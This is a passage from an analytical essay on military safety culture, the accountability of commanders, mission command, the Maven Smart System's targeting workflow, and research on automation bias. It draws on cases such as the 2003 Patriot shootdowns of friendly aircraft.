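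Surveys give a more favorable picture of naval aviation. In 2003 the anesthesiologist David Gaba and colleagues compared how staff at 15 hospitals and aviators in 226 naval squadrons answered 23 similar questions. About 5.6 percent of the aviators' answers suggested a poor safety climate, compared with 17.5 percent of the hospital workers'. This is good evidence that aviators thought well of their squadrons, but people's descriptions of their own organization can be unreliable. Wong and Gerras cite a survey in which 93 percent of more than 20,000 members of the Army said that its values, which include honesty and integrity, matched their own.

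### The case for strict accountability

Many officers think leniency would be a mistake. In 1952 the carrier Wasp cut the minesweeper Hobson in two, killing 176 men. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial about the collision, which naval officers still quote, argued that holding well-meaning captains accountable was cruel but necessary, because sailors will not trust leaders who don't have to answer for their actions. A captain also controls much that an outsider cannot see, such as how well the crew trains and who stands watch at night. If he knows he will lose his command after a grounding, even if someone else was steering, he has a strong reason to look for weaknesses before they cause one.

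Defenders of the current system can add that strictness and openness already coexist on the flight deck. Weick and his colleagues retell a story about a seaman on the Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to land ashore while they searched for the tool. The next day, the seaman's superiors praised him at a formal ceremony.

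But the ship lost only a few hours of flying because of his report, and a missing tool might well have turned up anyway. A captain who says that his ship is not ready may disrupt a whole deployment, which helps explain the reluctance that Rochlin and colleagues noticed. Strict accountability does the least harm to learning when everyone can see the failure, as with a grounding or a collision, and much more when only the person responsible knows about it, because *q* is then low. A navy could reasonably remove a captain who runs his ship aground while protecting one who reports that he nearly did.

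### New rules in 2025 and 2026

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told almost 800 senior leaders that he was ending the "zero-defect command culture", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*. He said officers who fear mistakes "execute not to lose, instead of to win".

The Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025) may also encourage honest reporting. In it, Hegseth ordered the services to cut or combine training not linked to warfighting. Wong and Gerras had recommended restraint in adding requirements, because soldiers have less reason to lie about tasks they have time to do.

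In another memo, Hegseth gave officials 45 days to revise the policy on adverse information in personnel records. The new policy was to require evidence that an allegation was more likely true than not, and to stop most promotion boards from considering the same information repeatedly. He also wanted to reinforce an existing rule that excludes most material more than ten years old. As supporters say, these changes would help officers recover from an honest mistake, but they would also apply to misconduct. The limits depend on how old and well proven an offense is, and do not distinguish error from recklessness as a just culture would.

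The changes to inspectors general, the officials who investigate complaints inside the services, are more controversial. Inspectors general now have seven duty days to judge whether a complaint is credible and either close it or start an investigation. Hegseth told the services to treat most complaints about events more than a year old as not credible, to keep records of people who complain repeatedly without evidence, and to consider using AI to sort complaints. In a separate system for discrimination complaints, he replaced anonymous reports with confidential ones. He said complainers and poor performers had "weaponized" the inspector general process. The deadline can help people who did nothing wrong, because a long investigation can stall their careers.

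Critics expect people to report less. Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) quoted current and former officials who feared that wrongdoing would go unreported. In the same story, Ali and Stewart noted that a tip to an inspector general's hotline led to the bribery case against a retired four-star admiral, who was sentenced to six years in prison. Newhouse's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (2025) found lawmakers of both parties worried that whistleblowers would be deterred. The Pentagon's inspector general was investigating Hegseth at the time (Defense One, 2025), although the new rules did not affect that case.

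The one-year limit seems especially risky. Someone who fears a commander may wait until one of them moves to another post, which can take two or three years. Together, the memos reduce the penalty for having made a mistake and increase the risk of complaining about somebody else's. A safety program needs people to report both their own mistakes and other people's, since a reckless officer is unlikely to report himself.

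In June 2026 Hegseth also ordered the services to develop a measure of "joint warfighting ability" for promotions, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave no details of how it would work. The aviation commission had found that extra office duties counted for more in promotion than flying, and the new measure could correct that. But it could also discourage candor if evaluators look only at results.

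The safety bodies are gaining authority, but some of the new rules emphasize blame. The aviation task force created in January 2026 brings the Joint Safety Council and the services together to look for shared risks. A 2024 law created a category for "major mishap incidents", which cause at least $500 million in damage and have unusually serious or complicated consequences. A general or admiral must investigate these, and if the investigation recommends holding someone accountable, Congress must receive an update on the case every 120 days. Congress also gets an annual account of the corrective actions the services have taken after mishaps.

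### Reporting an AI error

If an AI system labels a civilian truck as a missile launcher and an analyst notices the mistake before anyone fires, the error is at most a near miss, not a mishap, because it causes no damage or injury. A useful report of it would need details that a pilot's account of a bad landing would not.

| What the report should contain | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and its settings | To find other units with the same fault |
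| The images or other data that the model received | To run the case again |
| The output as it appeared on the screen | To tell a wrong answer from a confusing display |
| What the analyst did, and when | To learn how people catch such errors |
| What the truck really was, and how anyone found out | To confirm that the model was wrong |
| How many similar cases the model had handled | To calculate an error rate |

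Existing categories would record little of this. The Pentagon's list of human-factors causes includes a code for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation and another for buying unsuitable equipment. An investigator could not learn from either code which version of a model failed or on what data. Even with those details, engineers may not be able to reproduce the error if the vendor has since replaced the model, much as NORAD could not make its suspect chip fail again.

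No single person is well placed to report a model's error. The analyst knows what happened at the time but may never learn that the model's recommendation was wrong, particularly if the attack destroyed the evidence. The vendor can examine the model but may not know what the target was, and it has a commercial reason to blame the analyst. With a new aircraft, the Pentagon counts an accident as the contractor's until the plane has completed its post-production flight. Responsibility for a model doesn't pass at such a definite point if the vendor updates it every few months.

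The most practical solution is probably to have the system record every case automatically and the analyst add an explanation. The contract would require the vendor to report faults it finds and keep old versions available for testing. The military should hold its own copy of the records so that a vendor cannot easily conceal a fault. The records would also raise *q* for the analyst, because superiors could look up every recommendation he wrongly accepted. If they used the records to punish honest errors, analysts might start rejecting good recommendations to protect themselves. The services could reduce this risk by protecting the records as airlines protect pilots' flight data.

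Parts of a military system for reporting AI errors already exist in the rules for safety boards, hazard reports and recorded flight data. The law on the Joint Safety Council requires it to set standards for data on aircraft, simulators, vehicles and their operators, but does not mention software or AI. The council could probably cover AI errors under its general power to regulate mishap reporting, and the services may keep unpublished internal logs, so this omission does not prove that the military has no system for reporting such errors. But an order to create one would not be enough. The Pentagon ordered the services to adopt confidential aviation reporting, and years later they still had not fully done so.

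## Delegated command and AI-enabled centralization

An analyst who notices a model's error can prevent harm only with the authority and time to act. Perrow doubted that a risky system could combine local authority with the central control that fast events require. Armies faced this tension long before they had computers. AI could now move their decisions toward either headquarters or the units doing the fighting.

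### Orders that state a purpose

The US Army's command doctrine is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The doctrine goes back to Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought that a commander who kept intervening did other people's jobs and soon had more work than he could finish. Germany wrote the approach, called *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

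The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the current American version of delegated command, on the premise that nobody can know enough, or decide fast enough, to make every important choice in combat. Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge so that a division can cross a river. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the captain in command should look for another crossing without waiting for new orders, because he knows what the bridge was for. His superior remains responsible for the result.

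Two of the doctrine's seven principles, commander's intent and mission orders, concern what a superior tells subordinates. A unit has to develop the other five in training before it fights: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and a willingness to accept risk.

Trust has been a weak point. Shortly before the 2019 edition, General Stephen Townsend said many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere". War Room, the Army War College's online journal, doubted that new doctrine could fix this, because bureaucracy had made leaders at home bases distrustful and averse to risk. Officers who have spent years avoiding recorded mistakes are unlikely to start improvising in combat.

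The Army delegates more in some operations than in others. Leaders pursuing a retreating enemy get a lot of freedom because their units need little coordination. Headquarters keeps tighter control of an air assault or a river crossing, where many units must act in a fixed order. In Perrow's terms, the Army centralizes when coupling is tight and delegates when it is loose. This is sensible, but it does not solve his dilemma. A river crossing can also go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and the units crossing then need the freedom they lack under tighter control. Under Army doctrine, they should still use their initiative, but in a tightly timed operation they may have only moments to do so.

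### Authority that moves

Under mission command, a superior delegates authority to subordinates before the action starts. The deference to expertise that high-reliability theorists recommend is more flexible, because authority can move up, down or sideways during the action. People learn through shared training when to take over and when to give way.

*HRO Has Prominent History* (Roberts, 2003) gives an example of this failing. In February 2001, the submarine Greeneville surfaced into the Japanese fisheries training ship Ehime Maru off Hawaii, killing nine people. Roberts blames the collision partly on a sonar operator and another technician who did not question what their captain was doing, although their jobs required it. The captain had the authority to stop the maneuver, but neither man gave him a reason to do so.

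Both arrangements therefore need junior people who know something their superiors do not and are willing to say it. Modern networks mainly affect the first condition, because they let superiors see much of what their juniors see.

### Why networks pull decisions upward

The writer P. W. Singer described a four-star general who watched live drone video of a compound in Afghanistan for two hours, decided himself that it was a legitimate target, and chose the size of the bomb. He may have been right, but overhead video misses much of what a soldier in the street would notice, such as whether the neighbors are behaving normally. The usual argument for delegation is that the subordinate sees more, and a good enough picture at headquarters weakens this argument even if the picture is incomplete.

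AI makes the picture more persuasive because software has already found and labeled the important objects. Captain Stephanie Albanese warned in a 2025 paper that giving every level of command the same live information could weaken disciplined initiative. *Mission Command*, a list of research on the subject from the US Army Transformation and Training Command, includes her paper and treats AI's effect on trust between commanders as an open question.

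A central system that ranks targets also determines which problems get attention first. If a mortar is shelling a platoon, the lieutenant's request for an aircraft may have to compete with every other target in the region. Whoever set the ranking rules has partly decided whether he will get the aircraft before he asks for it.

Limited computing power is another reason for central control. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department could not use commercial data centers to train models on classified data, and that secure computing was scarce and expensive. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to build its own data centers and put containerized computers near the front. Until the Pentagon has enough of these containers, units will often depend on models running far away, and headquarters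 will have the answers before they do.

But a network can show different information to each level of command. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat differences in what each level knows as a strength of mission command. They would use AI to condense reports on their way up and to distill guidance on its way down. A general would then get less detail about each platoon, which would help him avoid interfering with it, unless he also asked for the video.

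### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video that analysts had no time to watch. The software company Palantir supplies the system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, reports that the version used by the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. A strike can go through the system as follows:

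1. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. A user clicks on the detection to move it into a list of targets being worked on.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

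Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible plans.

Maven had just over 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Every US combatant command uses it, and NATO (2026) announced that its own version became fully operational in June 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. According to Harper, the total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

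It also needs far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If everyone worked a 12-hour shift and the cell had to deal with 1,000 targets in a day, 20 people could spend a combined 14 minutes of work on each target, while 2,000 people could spend 24 hours. The forces fighting Iran surely had more than 20 people on the job, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. Still, a cell that saves this much labor has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

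CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, with no count of wrong targets with or without the system. If 1 percent of the 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 mistaken strikes. The rate could be much lower, and people make mistakes too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, observed that analysts who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things, but that doesn't show how accurate Maven is.

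Putting everything on one screen has a similar drawback. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Moving data between them by hand was slow, but an analyst who consulted several sources might notice that they disagreed. If everyone now sees the same mislabeled truck, their agreement doesn't confirm the label, just as the three command centers that all displayed NORAD's false attack in 1979 didn't confirm that it was real. However, engineers who find a fault in a shared system can correct it for everyone at once.

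Sometimes the center changes the system for reasons unrelated to faults. Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with a designation requiring its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. A captain who had learned where one model tended to go wrong would have to learn the weaknesses of another.

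Maven is also spreading to lower levels of command. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorized personnel their own accounts from October 1, 2026. The Army has been fielding the system so fast that its trainers were still preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators in early 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. A course that short may teach operators how to use the system, but it leaves very little time to learn when to distrust its output.

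A Maven account gives a Marine information, but his commanders still decide what he may do with it. Maven also makes it easier for them to supervise him. In 2026 the Marine Corps required units to file their situation reports through an app inside the system, DefenseScoop reported. A platoon leader can therefore see more of the battle than before, and his superiors can see more of his platoon. They could respond by letting him make more decisions or fewer.

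### AI in small units

Some officers and researchers expect AI to shift decisions to lower levels of command. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose squads include autonomous ground vehicles. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western armies may be especially well placed to use AI because they have a tradition of delegating.

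The strongest argument for this view is that large headquarters have become easy to find and destroy. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26*, a video about new Army doctrine, says the Army wants to replace the single large command post with a network of small, dispersed ones. If an enemy jams the links between them, each post has to work with the people and software it has. A small staff could do more of its own planning if AI took over the routine work. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that headquarters have grown so large that they already endanger mission command.

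American exercises show both tendencies. In Hawaii in February 2026, forward observers used a prototype command system to request artillery fire directly from their observation post. But the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* describes the same exercise alongside a new central office that units call when their data or connections fail. The observers could make the request themselves, but they depended on a network that others had to keep running.

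Ukrainian forces launch an estimated 200,000 remote-controlled drones a month, mostly from small crews who find and attack targets themselves. Gunners use Kropyva, a mapping app built by volunteers, on ordinary tablets. Some newer drones can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack after jamming cuts the connection. Under a government scheme, units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them on equipment they choose.

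These crews make many decisions that larger headquarters would once have made. But officials in Kyiv influence what crews attack, without giving orders, by setting how many points each kind of target is worth. Ukrainian officers have also complained about senior commanders who watch live drone video and direct small units from far away. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that cheap technology can make small units much more capable. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a person still flies most of the drones, and a count of confirmed hits does not show how often crews hit the wrong thing.

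### What the wargames found

Experiments with AI in military planning have measured speed better than error. In 2025 the US Air Force had software compete with human teams at planning air operations. The software produced plans in seconds, while people needed many minutes, but the general who described the results said not all of its plans were workable. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) found similar promise in an experimental planner called COA-GPT, but warned commanders not to depend too heavily on its numbers. Getting plans faster helps a staff little if finding the unworkable ones takes too long.

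Two games at the US Army War College in July 2025 show how that checking can fail. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team of Army staff officers planning a campaign in the Pacific with Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers discouraged the use of AI at first, but the team turned to it as soon as it was allowed. Donovan proposed a plan that looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it and discovered the flaw about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

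In the other game, student strategists wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. They settled on a much less aggressive policy than the AI had first suggested, so they did not defer to it on everything. But the instructor noticed that none of them had mentioned Taiwan, which the AI had not prompted them to do.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, and that relying on it uncritically threatens mission command. The first conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. Nobody had told GPT-4o about Taiwan, the students had missed it too, and the model was already more than a year old. Much stronger models have since replaced it. The players' behavior is more worrying because a better model would not necessarily change it. People may check a system less carefully if it is usually right. Wilcox and Metcalf call their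 evidence anecdotal, and they would need to run the same game many times with and without AI to show that it caused the delay.

The games also tested only one part of the problem. The officers with the flawed plan had equal access to the facts and half an hour to reconsider. The games did not include a distant junior soldier with contrary evidence and no authority. A study in The Republic of Agora (2025) compared three ways of organizing a military staff around AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Such research can help design a headquarters, but only an exercise with real units would show whether a warning from the field could stop a strike in time.

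### Who can still stop a mistake

Suppose a model labels a water truck as a missile launcher, but a patrol 300 yards away can see that it's a water truck. Whether the patrol can prevent an attack depends on who has the authority to order one.

If a commander at headquarters decides whether to strike, the soldiers have to find out that he is considering the truck as a target, reach him, and get him to believe them over his screen. This can easily take longer than the strike. Central control does protect against some other mistakes, since headquarters may know about a nearby hospital or another friendly unit that the patrol doesn't know about.

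If the patrol leader decides, he can look at the truck and hold his fire. This is the shortest route from noticing an error to stopping it, and it works even if the radio is dead. But he may be frightened, badly informed about the surrounding area or too inexperienced to question the label. In *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, Bellotti (2021) writes that intelligence analysts told her company that senior analysts had developed their judgment through years of dull junior work, which is the work managers most want to automate. Over time, an army that automates it may delegate decisions to people who have had less chance to learn how to make them.

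If software makes a decision, a commander has to settle most of it beforehand. David Petraeus, a retired general, and his co-author Flanagan argue that commanders will have to state which actions a machine may and may not take, precisely enough for it to follow (Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* reports their article). Such instructions resemble a mission order, but Moltke wanted subordinates who would recognize when events had made the plan obsolete. A program can do this only if it can detect that the truck, or the situation, falls outside what its commander had in mind, and a program that has already mislabeled the truck may well miss this too.

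The patrol can then stop the attack only if it has a way to interrupt the software and enough time to use it. Being able to intervene does little good if the operator believes the display or has only seconds to question it. Crews of the Patriot air-defense system could intervene in 2003, when their highly automated batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* attributes both shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures.

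Control of an army can also shift from a commander to software without anyone choosing it. A general who approves hundreds of targets a day, in an order ranked by software, still has full legal authority. But if he almost never rejects one, the software is making most of the decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons should also cover software that directs a force, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The proposal would not cover a general who still approves each target, however little thought he gives it. To detect that problem, the Pentagon would have to record how often people reject the software's recommendations and how often those rejections were correct.

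Wider access to Maven could give the patrol a better chance. If nearby units could see a planned strike on their own maps and briefly put it on hold, they would have something like the sailor's duty to halt a launch. The network that moves decisions up the chain of command would then also carry objections. Holds would sometimes let a real missile launcher escape, so commanders could reasonably refuse them when a launcher was about to fire. But many targets are buildings that will still be there in ten minutes, and a false alarm about one of those would do about as little harm as it does on a flight deck.

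## What operators know when computers inform them

Someone has to notice that the screen is wrong before anyone can stop a mistaken strike. That takes what US Navy crews call "having the bubble", which means keeping in mind a single picture of the whole tactical situation: where the nearby ships and aircraft are, what they are probably doing, which of the ship's own sensors and weapons are working, and what is likely to happen next. An officer who can no longer keep track of all this has "lost the bubble".

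Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that operators can't fully put it into words. Experienced operators may sense that a radar track is odd before they can explain why. *Research in nearly failure-free, high-reliability organizations* (Roberts and Rousseau, 1989), an article on research methods, used the phrase "having the bubble" as its subtitle and warned that technical complexity makes such workplaces hard for outsiders to study. Rochlin gave the phrase a larger role in his book *Trapped in the Net* (1997). He thought computers could make operators lose the bubble without anyone noticing.

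### How practice disappears

His argument begins with work done by hand. A carrier's radar operator who marks a plane's new position in grease pencil has to look at the old one, so he is almost bound to notice if the plane has turned or seems to have moved farther than it could have. Doing this for hours every day also gives him practice in building the picture himself.

When a computer does the plotting, the operator receives a finished picture that is usually more accurate than his own, and his job becomes watching it. Older operators still know how to build the picture, but their replacements may never learn. In the interview *Little crashes lead to big crashes* (Leonard, 1997), Rochlin argues that a whole generation of airline pilots had never developed the instincts to keep flying when the computers failed. *Dancing to the Beat of Computer Designers* (National Catholic Register) summarizes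 the underlying idea that people become experts through trial and error, and that computers leave them little room for error.

Organizations then use up the time the computer saves, which Rochlin called "slack consumption". In 1997 an air traffic controller who lost his mental picture of the traffic could still order planes to circle or stay on the ground while he recovered it. The industry wanted better computers so planes could fly closer together. Rochlin objected that controllers would then handle more traffic than anyone could follow unaided, and could not go back to the old method if the computers failed.

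The loss of skill stays hidden because the display is nearly always right. Suppose it is seriously wrong in one watch out of 1,000, and that practiced operators miss the error 10 percent of the time while unpracticed ones miss it 70 percent of the time. Over 1,000 watches, the unpracticed crew can expect seven times as many undetected errors as the practiced crew (0.7 versus 0.1), but both will probably have a clean record for years. Rochlin wanted designers to build in some inefficiency so that people had a chance to think before the next event.

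The carriers illustrate this argument but do not test it, because nobody compared crews who plotted by hand with crews who did not. Hand plotting also had limits. By the 1950s, fast jets could overwhelm people plotting with grease pencils, so the Navy began to develop computers for the job.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, thought Rochlin had lumped together different kinds of automation. In some modes of the Airbus A320, the thrust lever sets a target speed and the engines adjust to hold it. Pilots usually want a particular speed anyway, so the change arguably brings them closer to their task. Supervising an autopilot is a different job with its own difficulties. Ladkin also doubted that a lack of manual practice explained accidents in which pilots misunderstood what mode the automation was in or held on to a wrong diagnosis. Better manual flying skills would not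 have helped the crew before the 1989 crash near Kegworth in England, because they shut down the wrong engine and the immediate result seemed to confirm their choice.

Ladkin's criticism narrows the claim to the most important skill, working out what is going on. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this kind of skill by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. These results are close to what Rochlin predicted, although the study was small.

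Medicine offers larger numbers but a less controlled comparison. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. The patients or the workload might have changed too, but the clinics would have missed the drop if they had measured only examinations with AI.

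### ZOG and the unwritten ship

ZOG, the computer system on the Carl Vinson, posed the opposite problem, because the Navy had to enter the crew's knowledge into it before it could inform them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ZOG as an early form of hypertext, in which a user moves between linked screens of text. The Navy installed it on the carrier in the early 1980s to help officers look up who was responsible for what and plan the ship's work.

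To work as intended, the system needed a full account of the ship's work, which nobody had written down. Rochlin and colleagues thought in retrospect that this was nearly impossible without a major effort to collect the information, and crew turnover would soon have made any record outdated. Some of the knowledge might never have fitted into a database. For example, an entry could name the person who parks the aircraft, but recording how he senses that the deck is about to lock would be much harder.

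The Berkeley researchers mention ZOG only briefly, and one troubled project from the 1980s does not prove later systems will fail the same way. A modern language model can process a ship's manuals in minutes, but it has no access to conversations nobody recorded. Officers who assume its information is complete may stop asking the chief who knows more.

### Three incidents in Iraq

The US Army learned a hard lesson from the Patriot missile system about what crews know when a computer does most of the work. Patriot uses radar to find and classify missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles there. It had no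 general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On March 22, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, British investigators blamed factors including the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing, and the battery's autonomous operation. The Tornado was not broadcasting the coded radio reply that identifies a plane as friendly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. They had little besides their own screen to help them check the computer's classification.

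In a separate incident, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, destroying a radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the plane first.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. *Patriot Wars*, by the psychologist John Hawley and published by CNAS, recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy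 F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In a different account, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes, the system recommended firing and the operator approved without checking the evidence himself. In Hawley's account, a person instead started the launch by accident, and the safeguard contributed by turning an order to prepare into an order to shoot. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction, though a crew that fully understood the automatic mode could have foreseen it.

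Patriot fired in 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two, or 18 percent, against friendly aircraft. People sometimes describe the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's twelve engagements, but that figure includes one in which the Patriot was the target.

Patriot shot down two friendly planes in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one per 20,500, so the 18 percent figure does not mean that it misidentified a large share of the planes it detected. The two rates differ so much because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of its engagements. The designers had prepared for a heavy missile attack, but almost everything in the sky during the war was friendly.

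### What the Army had taught its crews

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defense against missiles a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements clearly worked, the ninth probably did, and no missile caused any damage. But the board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks nearly as well as people assumed.

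The board's other main criticism was that the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give crews more oversight and control, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Hawley had been uneasy about Patriot's automatic mode since the system's development. Its logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot worked in a much more crowded sky, and its rules could not handle ambiguous cases reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot faced ballistic missiles that flew too fast for people to control each interception. Near misses with friendly planes were reported, but none were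 shot down, and the Army came home more confident in the automation. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without effect.

In 2004 the commander at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defense center, asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought the Army had gone wrong long before that minute by trusting the system naively, not preparing crews to supervise it, and failing to see that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon by hand. People are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment.

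An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have ended the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley was probably right by the test James Reason recommended for judging errors, because another officer with the same training could easily have made the same mistake.

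The Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, but crews still normally use the automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The rule would reduce many risks, but it depends on the computer classifying the target correctly. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, so the rule alone would not have ensured manual control in either case. A human decision is also not enough if the information is bad, as when the crew of the USS Gettysburg misidentified friendly jets in 2024.

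### Experiments on automated advice

Psychologists can test in a laboratory how people respond to different displays, which accident investigators can't do with a real shootdown. Automation bias is their term for a tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking the evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem the system didn't flag, or to follow a recommendation that other information shows to be wrong.

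In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simplified flying task that involved responding to events on gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

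Experience does not remove the problem. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found similar errors among professional airline pilots. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that telling people to be careful does not prevent it.

In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course might make them more confident before it improves their judgment. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey,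 and the advice was a simple identification, without the fluent explanation that a language model can give for a wrong answer.

Newer studies with language models come mostly from medicine and programming. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. All had received at least 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who saw unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice worsens diagnoses, but not that the doctors would have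 done better alone.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2026 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave almost 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a group that used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details or did not pick out the right suggestion. A model's test score may therefore be a poor guide to how well an operator will do with it.

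An experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) bears more directly on Rochlin's fear that new operators will never learn the work. They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant, and then take a test. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. But participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code.

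None of these participants was tracking missiles, and newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones they used. Still, the results are consistent with the Army War College game in which officers built on a flawed plan because the machine had proposed it. The experiments are good reason to expect that military users will miss some errors, but they aren't enough to predict how many.

### What automation gives back

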